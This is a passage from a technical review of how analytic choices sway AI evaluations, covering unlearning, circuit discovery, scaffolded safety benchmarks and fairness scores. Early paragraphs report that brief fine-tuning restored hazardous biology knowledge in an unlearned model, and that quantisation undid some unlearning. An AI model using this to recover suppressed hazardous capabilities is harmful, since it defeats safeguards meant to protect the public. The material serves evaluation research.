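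Optimised prompts raise a similar concern. Feng and colleagues estimate that one such prompt can carry about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 bits in the correct answers it drew out of a model. In a separate experiment, a prompt optimised on a model that had memorised the test raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, so a prompt can raise scores without reversing any unlearning. This doesn't show that the prompt contained the answers, because it was optimised on only a handful of questions and may have helped the ordinary model use what it already knew.

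Other recoveries are too large to explain this way. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on a test of hazardous biology. Brief training on a few harmless examples raised its score to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning. A few unrelated examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to a third of the test, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

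Quantisation, a routine step before deployment, can reverse which of two unlearning methods appears better. Fan and colleagues used NPO and RMU to make models unlearn the contents of books, then measured how much knowledge of the books remained. At full precision, NPO scored 2.1 and RMU 24.4, where lower means more forgetting. After the strongest quantisation, NPO scored 30.3 and RMU 8.2. But RMU's score on knowledge that was meant to be retained also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, which means that much of its apparent improvement came from general damage to the model. On WMDP, the same quantisation hardly changed either method's multiple-choice score.

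### Training seeds and unlearning seeds

Random numbers enter an unlearning experiment at least twice. The *training seed* fixes the randomness in training the original model, such as the order of the data, and the *unlearning seed* fixes the randomness in unlearning. Researchers commonly train one model, run unlearning on it several times with different unlearning seeds, and report the spread of the results.

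Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, show why this can fail. Suppose an analyst trains I models and unlearns each one J times. The variance of the average result is

σ²_train / I + σ²_unlearn / (I × J),

where σ_train and σ_unlearn are the standard deviations due to the two kinds of seed. If they are 4 and 3 points, ten unlearning runs from one trained model give a variance of 16 + 9/10 = 16.9, or a standard error of about 4.1 points. Ten trained models with one run each give 16/10 + 9/10 = 2.5, or about 1.6 points. More unlearning runs from a single trained model could never bring the error below 4.

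Training usually costs more than unlearning, so one run per trained model isn't always the best use of a budget. The most efficient J is about

√(σ²_unlearn / σ²_train × cost of training / cost of unlearning).

In the example, if training costs 16 times as much as unlearning, this gives √(9/16 × 16) = 3 runs per trained model.

Lanyon and colleagues estimated how much results for image classifiers vary with the training seed and with the unlearning seed, using 75 training seeds and ten unlearning seeds for each. For UNSIR, a method that first damages and then repairs the model, accuracy on a forgotten class had standard deviations of about 6.2 points across training seeds and 4.8 across unlearning seeds. A corrected version of another method, SSD, uses no randomness, so repeated runs from one trained model give identical results and an apparent error of zero, but its results varied by about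 21 points between trained models. When the task was to forget part of a class, Random Labels, which trains on deliberately wrong labels, varied more with the unlearning seed (about 6.6 points) than with the training seed (about 2.7).

The evidence for language models is thinner. Lanyon and colleagues trained five models on TOFU and unlearned 1% of it from each. For some methods, TOFU's "forget quality" score varied over nearly its whole range across the five models. Part of that spread comes from the score itself, which is the p-value of a test for differences between the unlearned model and the retain model. Even if unlearning worked perfectly, the p-value could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. It also depends on the number of questions, so a difference that isn't significant with 40 questions can be highly significant with 400. The size of the difference, with an error bar, would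 be easier to interpret.

*SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon et al., 2026) tested unlearning on face-recognition models with ten seeds. When the task was to forget a random 0.1% of the images, Random Labels left one type of model an average of 48.9 points less accurate on those images than a retrained model, with a standard deviation of 34.0. SSD left another type 55.0 points less accurate, with a standard deviation of 38.0. A test with a single seed could easily have found either near-perfect unlearning or a severe failure. Even the ten-seed averages have standard errors of about 11 and 12 points.

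Each seed changed not only training but also the random steps inside the unlearning method and which images the model had to forget, so these spreads have several sources. The forget set had only about 18 images, so the random choice of images could add as much as 12 points to the standard deviation of each model's accuracy. Most of the variation must have other causes. How much the seed matters also depends heavily on the task. When the task was to forget a whole person, several methods matched the retrained model's accuracy on that person exactly with every seed.

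### Is it unlearning or suppression?

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of what researchers call unlearning only suppresses outputs. They would reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set F from a model trained on data D. Because training is random, they define success in terms of distributions:

Dist(unlearned models, models retrained on D without F) ≤ τ,

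where Dist is a chosen measure of distance and τ is a tolerance. Refusing questions, scrambling activations and filtering replies are different goals in their view, and each needs its own name and tests. WMDP doesn't specify which training data to remove and has no retrained model for comparison, so they classify it as a test of capability suppression.

They illustrate the difference with a model trained on mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. If the model later refuses to answer those problems, it passes a test that checks whether it reproduces the solutions. But the unauthorised data may still make it better at mathematics than a model retrained without that data.

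Yoon and colleagues accept that keeping a model from revealing something, which may be all users care about, is often enough when the goal is to control outputs. If retraining a large model is impossible, they ask researchers to name the best available substitute or make a weaker claim. They also consider the objection that a retrained model may make things up, as the one in the paired TOFU questions did, or still know the facts from other sources. They reply that unlearning is only meant to remove the influence of the forget set, so a developer who wants a refusal is asking for something else. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if qualifiers such as "data unlearning" came with matching evidence.

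The retrained model is a less definite standard than this argument suggests. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) point out that developers train language models in stages, and that the order of the stages affects the result. They trained copies of several models on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to one of the datasets. For one small Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the targeted answers by 7.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 0.2 when it had learned them last. They also proved, for a simplified linear model, that the gap between two such copies grows exponentially with the number of gradient ascent steps, so that eventually at most one of them can match a given retrained model.

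An evaluation that uses a retrained model therefore needs to specify the training order as well as the data, and an analyst can vary that order like any other setting. The theorem applies only to gradient ascent, and the experiments cover only methods that train on just the forget set. All eight methods in the *OpenUnlearning* comparison also train on the retain set, which may reduce their dependence on order. Researchers could check this quickly, since Lanyon and colleagues trained a TOFU model of the size used in that comparison in about ten minutes.

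## What have full multiverses of AI evaluations found?

Two arXiv searches, one for multiverse analyses of steering and one for multiverse analyses of unlearning, found no full example among papers since June 2025. Neither search covered model editing. The closest work on unlearning, by Lanyon and colleagues, focuses on random seeds.

Researchers have run full multiverses on three related questions: which parts of a language model produce a behaviour, whether the software around a model makes its answers less safe, and whether a prediction model treats racial groups equally. In all three studies, the conclusions varied widely with the analysis choices. The headline numbers also depend on which specifications were included, and in two of the studies, further calculation from the published figures noticeably changes the interpretation of the results.

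### Looking for a circuit in GPT-2

A *circuit* is a small part of a model that is supposed to explain one behaviour. Researchers treat the model as a network of components joined by edges that carry information between them. They test the edges by *ablation*, replacing what an edge carries with something uninformative, such as its average value or its value on an altered prompt, and measuring how much the behaviour changes. The edges with the largest effects form the circuit.

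In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale asks whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would arrive at the same explanation. The question is also a legal one, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic, and a circuit is an obvious candidate for such evidence. Mahale studied GPT-2 small, an old model with 156 components and 32,491 edges, on the standard task of completing a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to" with the right name.

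| Decision | Options | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | 7 | What the software uses to rank edges |
| Ablation | 7 | What replaces the signal on a removed edge |
| Corruption | 4 | How to alter the prompts that supply the replacement |
| Evaluation metric | 4 | How to score a circuit |
| Threshold | 3 | How good the score must be |
| Prompt variant | 2 | How to word the task |
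| Seed | 5 | Which prompts end up in the sample |

Mahale took every option from a published implementation. Two of the seven ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, so ablation and corruption together have 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations, not 28, and the whole grid has 18,480 specifications. Every run with one of the discovery objectives crashed because of a bug in the software library, which left 15,840 specifications.

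A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour mostly happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves. Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement, and the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement (41.1%) attributes the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28.5%) attributes it to a few components, mainly in late layers. Ignoring size, 47.9% of the statements name early layers and 43.6% name late ones, so two of these statements drawn at random would contradict each other about 42% of the time, with one naming early layers and the other late.

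Agreeing on one decision in advance helps less than one might hope. If all analysts use the same evaluation metric, the flip rate falls to 59.4%. Fixing the ablation method or the discovery objective lowers it by only 3 points each, and fixing the seed by 0.1. The seven reductions add up to about 25 points, roughly a third of the total, so most of the disagreement seems to come from combinations of choices. (The sum is only a rough guide, because the surviving specifications are unevenly spread over the grid.)

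The flip rate depended little on how Mahale grouped circuits by size. Ten other groupings, including one that leaves size out of the statement, gave rates between 57% and 77%.

### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Two circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied the input statistics while keeping the task the same, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found structurally distinct circuits that carried out the same computation. If this holds generally, a high flip rate reflects only which of many equivalent circuits an analyst happened to find.

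The circuits in Mahale's study differ in structure, with the median pair sharing only 4% of its edges. To find out whether they also behave differently, Mahale recorded which examples each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but Cohen's κ was only 0.015, barely above chance. The circuits were right about equally often but not on the same examples, so they are not interchangeable.

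This reply is weaker than it looks, because many of the circuits hardly perform the task. The smallest have ten edges and choose the right one of two names in 51% of examples, which is about chance. If two such circuits agree only as often as chance predicts, that is not evidence that they use different mechanisms. The largest circuits get about 95% right, so a low κ between them reflects a small number of errors that fall on different examples.

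The ten-edge circuits account for 2,492 of the 7,561 statements, almost a third. Each decision behind them may be defensible, but an analyst who saw an accuracy of 51% would probably not accept the result as an explanation. Leaving these circuits out raises the modal share from 41% to 61% and lowers the flip rate to about 59%. The 61% and 59% figures are new calculations from the published counts and assume that all ten-edge circuits are in the smallest size class. The explanations would still be unstable, but less so than in the full analysis.

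Mahale and Bayat Makou could both be right, because they varied different things. Changing only the prompt variant or the prompt sample hardly affected Mahale's statements either.

### Pooling circuits of different sizes

Circuit size results from the seven decisions, mainly from the combination of ablation and corruption, which explains 79% of the variance in size. The selected circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and comparing circuits of such different sizes distorted several of the study's results.

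To compare the discovered circuits with chance, Mahale drew random edge sets of the same size and turned them into statements with the same program.

| Flip rate | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes pooled | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Only circuits of equal size compared | 27.5% | 42.3% |

When only circuits of equal size are compared, the discovered circuits seem more stable than random ones. They seem less stable in the pooled comparison because almost half of the specifications select circuits of 1,000 or more edges. A random set that large touches every component in the model, so it always leads to the same statement, which lowers the pooled flip rate for random circuits.

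The second row also averages unlike cases. Discovered circuits are more stable than random ones up to 200 edges and less stable from 500 to 2,000, where random circuits have little or no room to vary. The 27.5% combines a flip rate of about 45% for circuits with up to 2,000 edges (a new calculation) with a rate of zero for circuits with 5,000 or more. These larger circuits cover so much of the model that the program can describe them in only one way, so their zero rate is not evidence that the method is reliable.

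A third pooled result also did not hold consistently within single sizes. Mahale had predicted that the statements would disagree more than the circuits' actual behaviour does, and the pooled gap was 33 points, well above the registered threshold of 10. In the ten single-size cases, the gap missed that threshold six times and was negative five times.

The flip rates of 73% and 27% measure different things. The 73% is how often two analysts' statements would differ if each made their own choices, which will give them circuits of different sizes. The 27% is how often their statements would differ if their circuits happened to be the same size. For statements about layers alone, Mahale got a same-size rate of 27.1%.

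Steering evaluations could have the same problem if some specifications select a much stronger vector than others.

### Specifications without a result

No circuit met the threshold in 52.3% of specifications, so these produced no statement. The failure rate was only 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the analyst removes the circuit. It was 77.9% for sufficiency, which measures how much remains when the analyst keeps only the circuit, and 63% and 68% for the other two metrics. As a result, comprehensiveness supplies 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%, which gives that metric's results more weight in the modal share.

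Mahale disclosed this imbalance before fixing the plan and reported the rates for each metric. "No circuit found" could also be counted as a conclusion, since an analyst who had chosen those settings would have concluded that. It would then replace "early layers" as the most common outcome, with 52.3% of all specifications, and the flip rate would change by less than 7 points, to about 67%.

### A rule for accepting evidence

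Mahale proposes a test for deciding whether an interpretability claim is stable enough to file with a regulator. The filer lists the defensible specifications, with a citation for each option, and publishes the program that turns results into statements. The claim is *filable* at tolerance α if

modal share ≥ 1 − α.

The loosest tolerance that Mahale registered, 20%, requires at least 80% of specifications to lead to the same statement. For the GPT-2 result, 41.1% do. Mahale tried six versions of the statement, written for two audiences at three levels of detail, and all six failed. The simplest version, which allows only two possible statements, reaches 72.9%.

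The rule is attractive because regulators don't have to decide which analytic choice is right, but it is more lenient than it sounds. Suppose exactly 80% of specifications agree and the other 20% all share a second conclusion. Two analysts who each picked a specification at random would disagree 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 32% of the time, and more often if the minority were divided. That exceeds the 20% flip rate that Mahale used as the threshold for instability.

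The rule also favors vague descriptions, since a program that gives every circuit the same description would pass with a modal share of 100%. A filer could improve the score by listing fewer options. Mahale's protocol exposes such tactics by requiring the full list, the flip rate and the discard rates, but someone still has to read them critically.

All these numbers come from one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, with three seeds instead of five, along with criteria for success and failure. One arXiv search and one web search found no results from it.

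### Does the software around a model make it less safe?

Companies usually put a language model inside a *scaffold*, software that breaks up tasks, calls the model several times or gives it tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change how safely models answer. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The four benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench combined). After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

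| Configuration | What happens | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers in one call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers | 68.6% |

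Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, or one more unsafe answer in every 14. The other two scaffolds each lowered it by 0.8 points, which is within the 2-point limit Gringras had registered for a difference too small to matter.

Gringras listed 29 analytic decisions in advance and planned 1,000 to 2,000 specifications with 500 permutations, but the two published curves are smaller. The main curve has 18 specifications, which combine three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models, and two ways of treating answers that the scoring program could not read. The other curve is exploratory and varies nine decisions over 384 specifications. Both are reported with counts of significant results, which are not a joint test, as the invented steering example showed.

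The results for map-reduce look robust. All 18 specifications in the main curve showed a significant loss, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73, where 1 would mean no difference and 0.5 would mean that the odds of a safe answer had halved. Of the 256 map-reduce specifications in the larger curve, 249 also showed a loss and 233 were significant.

The multi-agent results were much less stable. The main analysis found a small but significant loss of safety, while 74.2% of specifications in the exploratory curve found a significant improvement. The two curves cover different models and different decisions, so we can't tell from these totals which choice reversed the sign. Significance also depended on how uncertainty was estimated. An early version of the main curve treated all answers as independent. When Gringras accounted for every configuration answering the same questions, 13 of the 54 comparisons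 changed from non-significant to significant.

### A robust result that depends on one benchmark

The unanimous finding that map-reduce does harm partly reflects which benchmarks the main curve allowed analysts to drop. Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points and also lowered BBQ scores, but it hardly changed sycophancy scores (+0.4) and raised scores on the refusal benchmark by 8.4. Analysts could keep all four benchmarks, drop sycophancy or drop the refusal benchmark. Either exclusion removes a benchmark on which map-reduce did no harm on average, so it can only make map-reduce look worse.

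No specification drops TruthfulQA. According to a new calculation from the published averages, dropping it would shrink the overall loss from 7.3 points to about 1.5, which is within Gringras's 2-point margin. The finding that map-reduce lowers scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ is well supported, but the claim that it makes models less safe overall depends on the mix of benchmarks.

Averaging over models can hide just as much variation. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, but the pooled change was 0.4 points.

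### Multiple choice against free text

TruthfulQA and BBQ are multiple-choice tests, and map-reduce tends to remove the choices. In the calls Gringras traced, only 8 of the 423 prompts for working on one part of a question included answer options, although about half of the original questions in that sample had them. Gringras then repeated 200 of the questions with the options added to every such prompt. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4. The change also altered the prompts in other ways, so these shares don't isolate the effect of the missing options.

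To study the format directly, Gringras asked five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

In free text, the models look 5 to 20 points safer on the three safety benchmarks and 9 points less capable on MMLU than in multiple choice, so no single correction would convert scores from one format to the other. The comparison also mixes the change in format with a change in scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the free text. The row on facts about AI is based on only ten questions, and its confidence interval runs from −16 to +15 points.

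The format can change which model ranks first. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 leads Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in multiple choice, but Opus leads by 75% to 60% in free text. With 70 questions, each lead is a little under two standard errors, while the 30-point swing between formats is about 2.6 standard errors. This estimate treats a model's repeated answers to a question as one and ignores the pairing of questions. As with editing and steering, the two formats need separate specification curves.

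### Findings that a keyword rule would have produced

The refusal benchmark uses free text, so scoring it requires deciding whether each reply is a refusal. An earlier version of Gringras's study searched for typical refusal phrases. The current version uses an LLM judge, as the registered plan specified. The two methods agreed poorly across 11,622 replies (κ = 0.35), and Gringras compared five exploratory findings under both.

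| Finding | Keyword rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek's change on borderline questions | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Intermediate calls that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Types of safety behaviour among models | Three distinct types | Distinct only on clear-cut questions |

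Only the first finding holds under both the keyword rule and the judge. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated the other four, partly because it counted long reasoning as partial compliance. A second judge agreed with the first on 94.7% of the 3,451 labels compared (κ = 0.86), so switching judges would change the results far less than going back to keywords. The keyword rule is therefore not an admissible alternative to the judge.

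Reading raw prompts and replies revealed two other errors that the specification curve had not, both in a side experiment with commercial agent software. In the first, a scoring program looked for a single capital letter and read the "I" in "I can determine that" as an answer. Correcting this shrank the gap between two products from 48 points to 15. In the second, models never chose the "unknown" option in BBQ, which looked like severe bias until Gringras noticed that the prompts had left out the options.

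Corrections to the data also changed a published conclusion. In March 2026, Gringras reported that all three scaffolds made models less sycophantic, by 2.1 to 2.5 points. The current version excludes 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and 66 that had the wrong prompt. Only the multi-agent improvement of 2.1 points is still significant. Neither specification curve could have included these errors, because analysts can only list a mix-up as a decision if they already suspect it.

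Gringras built most of the test software with the help of Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When that model is left out, the loss caused by map-reduce shrinks to 5.6 points but remains highly significant. The small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant and stay within the 2-point margin.

### One model, 28 fairness scores

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to conventional prediction models before either of these studies. Their models use US census data to predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. They measured fairness between racial groups with the *equalized odds difference*. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of insured people in one group and 60% in another, and wrongly labels 10% and 15% of the uninsured as insured. The gaps between the groups are 0.20 and 0.05, and the score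 is the larger gap, 0.20. A score of 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is completely unfair.

Nine design decisions, such as the type of model, the treatment of age and income, and the cut-off for a positive prediction, gave 61,440 combinations. Their scores covered the entire range from 0 to 1. Fairness correlated only weakly with predictive performance (0.15), so a developer could often choose a fairer design with little loss of performance.

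Simson and colleagues then varied only how they evaluated each model. They used two ways of grouping people by race, two rules about excluding small groups and seven test populations, giving 28 evaluations per model and 1,720,320 scores in total. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 when they compared every racial group with every other, and 0.02 when they compared the white majority with everyone else combined.

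Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking", and their results show how easy it would be. These results do not show that a model's fairness is uncertain by 0.9, because some of the choices, such as evaluating only residents of San Francisco or only US citizens, change the estimand. Simson and colleagues also strongly discourage another of the choices, excluding small groups. Very small groups probably account for much of the spread. The smallest one makes up 0.01% of the data, and if a group has only two insured people in the test set, its rate of correct identification can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The score depends on the largest gap between any two groups, so such a group can easily determine it.

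The study covers one dataset and one fairness metric. Its broad list of choices suits its purpose of showing what a developer could get away with.

### Which decisions mattered most?

| Study | Result that varies | Most influential | Least influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation Multiplicity* | Statement about a circuit | Evaluation metric: fixing it lowers the flip rate by 13.8 points | Seed: 0.1 points |
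| Gringras | Whether an answer is safe | Benchmark: 15.1% of the variance | Scaffold, and its interaction with the model: 0.5% each |
| Simson and colleagues | Fairness score, with a fixed evaluation | How the data are split into training and test sets: 37.5% of the variance | Most of the other design decisions: under 1% each |

These percentages are not comparable across rows. Gringras's figures describe variation between single answers, each either safe or unsafe, and most of that variation is unrelated to any experimental factor. The differences between average scores of 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6% account for only about 0.4% of the variance, even though the drop to 68.6% is sizeable. The figures also cover only the experiment itself. Gringras gives no breakdown for the analytic decisions in the two curves.

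The rankings are still informative. In both language-model studies, the most influential choice was about measurement. It was the metric in the circuits study and the benchmark in the safety study, where the answer format also changed scores more than most scaffolds did. In the fairness study, the most influential decision was whether to balance the training and test sets by outcome, by race, by both or not at all, which many developers would consider routine. This surprised Simson and colleagues, who did not isolate the reason.

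Seeds mattered little in the two studies that varied them. Mahale's seed only selected the prompts, and Simson and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated their analysis with five seeds. Neither study retrained a language model, so these results don't conflict with the large seed effects in unlearning.

Combinations of choices also mattered in both of these studies. In the fairness multiverse, the interaction between the data split and the prediction cut-off explained another 31% of the variance, while the cut-off alone explained 8%. A cut-off based on the most extreme 10% of predictions produced the least fair models when the split was balanced by outcome, but the fairest on average under every other kind of split. A developer who tested cut-offs under only one kind of split could have recommended the least fair one for another.

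## How can a multiverse be run when it is too large to enumerate?

Analysts rarely have to repeat a whole experiment for every specification, because many choices only affect the scoring of saved replies. If that still leaves too much work, they can run a sample of the specifications or fit a model that predicts the missing results. AI agents can also do much of the work, but the instructions given to them then become another choice that affects the results.

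### Reusing saved outputs

Suppose a team tests three unlearning methods with five seeds, four prompt templates, three LLM judges and four success thresholds. That makes 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 720 specifications, but far fewer expensive steps:

- Each method needs one unlearning run per seed, which makes 15 interventions.
- Each of the 15 resulting models answers the test questions under four templates, which makes 60 generation passes.
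- Three judges rate each of the 60 sets of replies, which makes 180 judging passes.
- The four thresholds cost almost nothing, because a program only compares the saved ratings with a different number.

If an unlearning run takes two hours of computing, a generation pass 15 minutes and a judging pass five minutes, the whole multiverse takes 30 + 15 + 15 = 60 hours. Repeating every step for every specification would take 1,680 hours. The computing time that an extra option adds depends on how early in the pipeline it comes.

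| Addition | New work | Extra hours | Extra specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold | None | 0 | 180 |
| A judge | 60 judging passes | 5 | 240 |
| A template | 15 generation and 45 judging passes | 7.5 | 180 |
| A seed | 3 unlearning runs, 12 generation and 36 judging passes | 12 | 144 |
| A method | 5 unlearning runs, 20 generation and 60 judging passes | 20 | 240 |

Testing the original model as a baseline adds two hours. The team would draw one specification curve per method, each with 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 specifications, and average each point over the five seeds.

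To make reuse possible, the team should save every prompt and full reply, labelled by item, method and seed. It should also save the modified weights (or the steering vector) so that it can add a template later. It should save each judge's numerical ratings, along with the judge's version and instructions, because a bare "pass" or "fail" can't be re-scored with another threshold. If any specification uses answer probabilities, the team should save those too, since nobody can recover them from the text. To compare length limits, the team can generate replies at the longest limit and shorten them afterwards.

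Some choices that seem to need only re-scoring can also change which model is scored. If the team picks the length of unlearning that scores best with judge A, a different length may score best with judge B. The team then needs saved replies from every length it considered, or new runs.

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) divides the work in a similar way on a smaller scale. The researchers repeated the generation step with five seeds on only 10% of their benchmark, and the scores varied little. A second judge then re-evaluated two pairs of models, and the order of one pair changed.

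Testing half as many items also cuts generation and judging roughly in half, but raises each specification's standard error by about 40%. This loss of precision can be worthwhile because extra items don't reduce the variation between specifications. In simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), confidence intervals that ignored this variation missed the true value more often as the number of items grew. With too few items, though, specifications will disagree by chance, which inflates the flip rate.

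### Sampling specifications

If steering works under a share p of all specifications, the share in a random sample of n has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). This is largest when p is one half, so with 200 specifications the standard error is at most √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. It hardly depends on the size of the full multiverse, so a sample of 200 gives nearly as precise an estimate for two billion specifications as for 2,000.

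However, random sampling may save less time than expected. If the unlearning team drew 200 of its 720 specifications at random, it would almost certainly still need all 15 unlearning runs, about 59 of the 60 generation passes and about 131 of the 180 judging passes. It would save only four or five of the 60 hours.

Sampling the slow stage works better. The team could pick five of the 15 unlearned models at random and run all 48 measurement specifications on each, which gives 240 specifications in 20 hours. But results from the same model tend to agree. In the worst case, where all 48 always agree, the team would effectively have five observations and a standard error of up to 22 points, not the 3.2 that the formula gives for 240.

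A sample can also miss rare failures. Rewolinski and colleagues built an artificial multiverse of 4,096 specifications in which one decision lowers accuracy by 30 points when six others are all set a certain way, and otherwise has no effect. Only 32 specifications fail this way, and a random sample of 200 would miss all of them about 20% of the time. Sampling is therefore good for estimating shares and medians but poor for finding the worst case.

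*Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (Liu, Althoff and Heer, 2023) compares three ways of choosing which specifications to run first. Uniform sampling gives every specification the same chance of being drawn. Round robin goes through the options of every decision in turn and, for each option, draws an unused specification that includes it. Sketching favours specifications that would have the most influence on a simple regression.

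The methods differ in how much of the multiverse they must run before they rank the influential decisions correctly. On a real multiverse of 2,977 specifications, round robin needed 9.7% on average, sketching 10.4% and uniform sampling 16.2%. Round robin did especially well when one decision had 50 options, needing 18% compared with 48% for uniform sampling. It had no advantage when the effect came from an interaction between two decisions.

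Round robin and sketching deliberately over-sample rare options, which distorts the average result unless the analyst gives over-sampled specifications less weight. For example, if an option appears in 10% of the multiverse but 30% of the sample, its specifications should get about a third of the weight they would otherwise have. Even without this weighting, a good running order lets a team find a broken option early and stop.

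### Fractional designs

An analyst can choose a balanced subset of specifications, called a *fractional factorial design*, instead of sampling at random. The formality example had eight specifications with LLM judges. In the balanced half below, every option appears twice.

| Template | Judge | Cut-off | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | 6 | 15 |
| Plain | B | 8 | 7 |
| Chat | A | 8 | −1 |
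| Chat | B | 6 | 7 |

This half gives the right answer for the template (an average of 11 points for plain and 3 for chat) and for the cut-off (11 and 3). But both judges average 7, even though judge A gives 4 points more than judge B in every matched pair of the full eight results. The interaction between template and cut-off happens to cancel the difference between the judges, and these four results can't separate the two effects, a problem statisticians call *aliasing*.

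Larger designs can shift the aliasing to combinations of decisions that probably matter less. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains that a design's *resolution* determines which interactions it can confuse. A resolution V design does not confuse the effects of single decisions and pairs of decisions with one another.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses such a design to study five optional features of language-model training. The researchers coded each feature as +1 or −1 and trained the 16 of 32 possible combinations whose five codes multiply to +1, with two seeds each. The effect of one feature is then mixed only with the interaction of the other four, and the interaction of two features only with the interaction of the other three. The results are reliable if these three-way and four-way interactions are small.

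A smaller resolution IV design separates the effects of single decisions from interactions between pairs, but mixes those interactions with each other. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses one to test four components with eight combinations instead of 16. The results predicted that an untested combination would be best, so the researchers ran it separately. This check is worth copying because a prediction from a fraction of the combinations can be wrong for the one that interests the reader.

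### Predicting the missing results

A *surrogate model* is a statistical model that predicts the results of specifications nobody has run. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduces PromptEval, which estimates how a model's score varies over 100 prompt templates using the same compute as two ordinary evaluations. It tests each template on only a few questions and combines information across templates and questions.

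Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, brought multiverse analysis to machine learning with a more general surrogate. They wanted to cover continuous settings such as the *learning rate*, the size of each training step, which have infinitely many possible values. Their surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar settings tend to give similar results and gives both a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested setting. The procedure has four steps:

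1. Run an initial set of well-spread settings.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the results.
3. Run the settings that would most reduce the total uncertainty over the whole space.
4. Repeat until the question has a clear answer.

The third step aims to explore, whereas ordinary tuning looks for the best result. Bell and colleagues used both methods on two settings of a simple classifier, with 23 further runs each. The search for the best result suggested a single good region, while exploration showed a long plateau where many pairs of settings worked equally well.

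Bell and colleagues first compared two training algorithms, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. An earlier study had found that SGD produced better image classifiers, but in two replications the advantage disappeared after tuning ε, a minor setting of Adam. Bell and colleagues varied both ε and the learning rate. SGD did better at learning rates from 0.001 to roughly 0.3, and Adam did better outside that range, although the results at high rates were uncertain. (The paper gives the upper limit as about 3, but this is outside the range it tested, and the exponent is probably missing a minus sign.) The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the difference between the algorithms, and ε explained almost none.

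In the second case study, Bell and colleagues tested whether training on larger batches of examples makes a model less accurate on new data. They varied the batch size, learning rate, type of model and dataset. Accuracy did not drop as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size, so they found no consistent evidence that large batches in themselves reduce accuracy.

The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker. Of 224 training runs, 124 failed to converge or to fit the training data well enough. Another 22 were on a dataset where no model got more than 1% of the test images right, which leaves 78 useful runs on two related datasets. A formal comparison favoured an interaction between batch size and learning rate by only 1.7 to 1, or 2.9 to 1 without the failed dataset. The similar pattern across all three types of model is stronger evidence than those odds.

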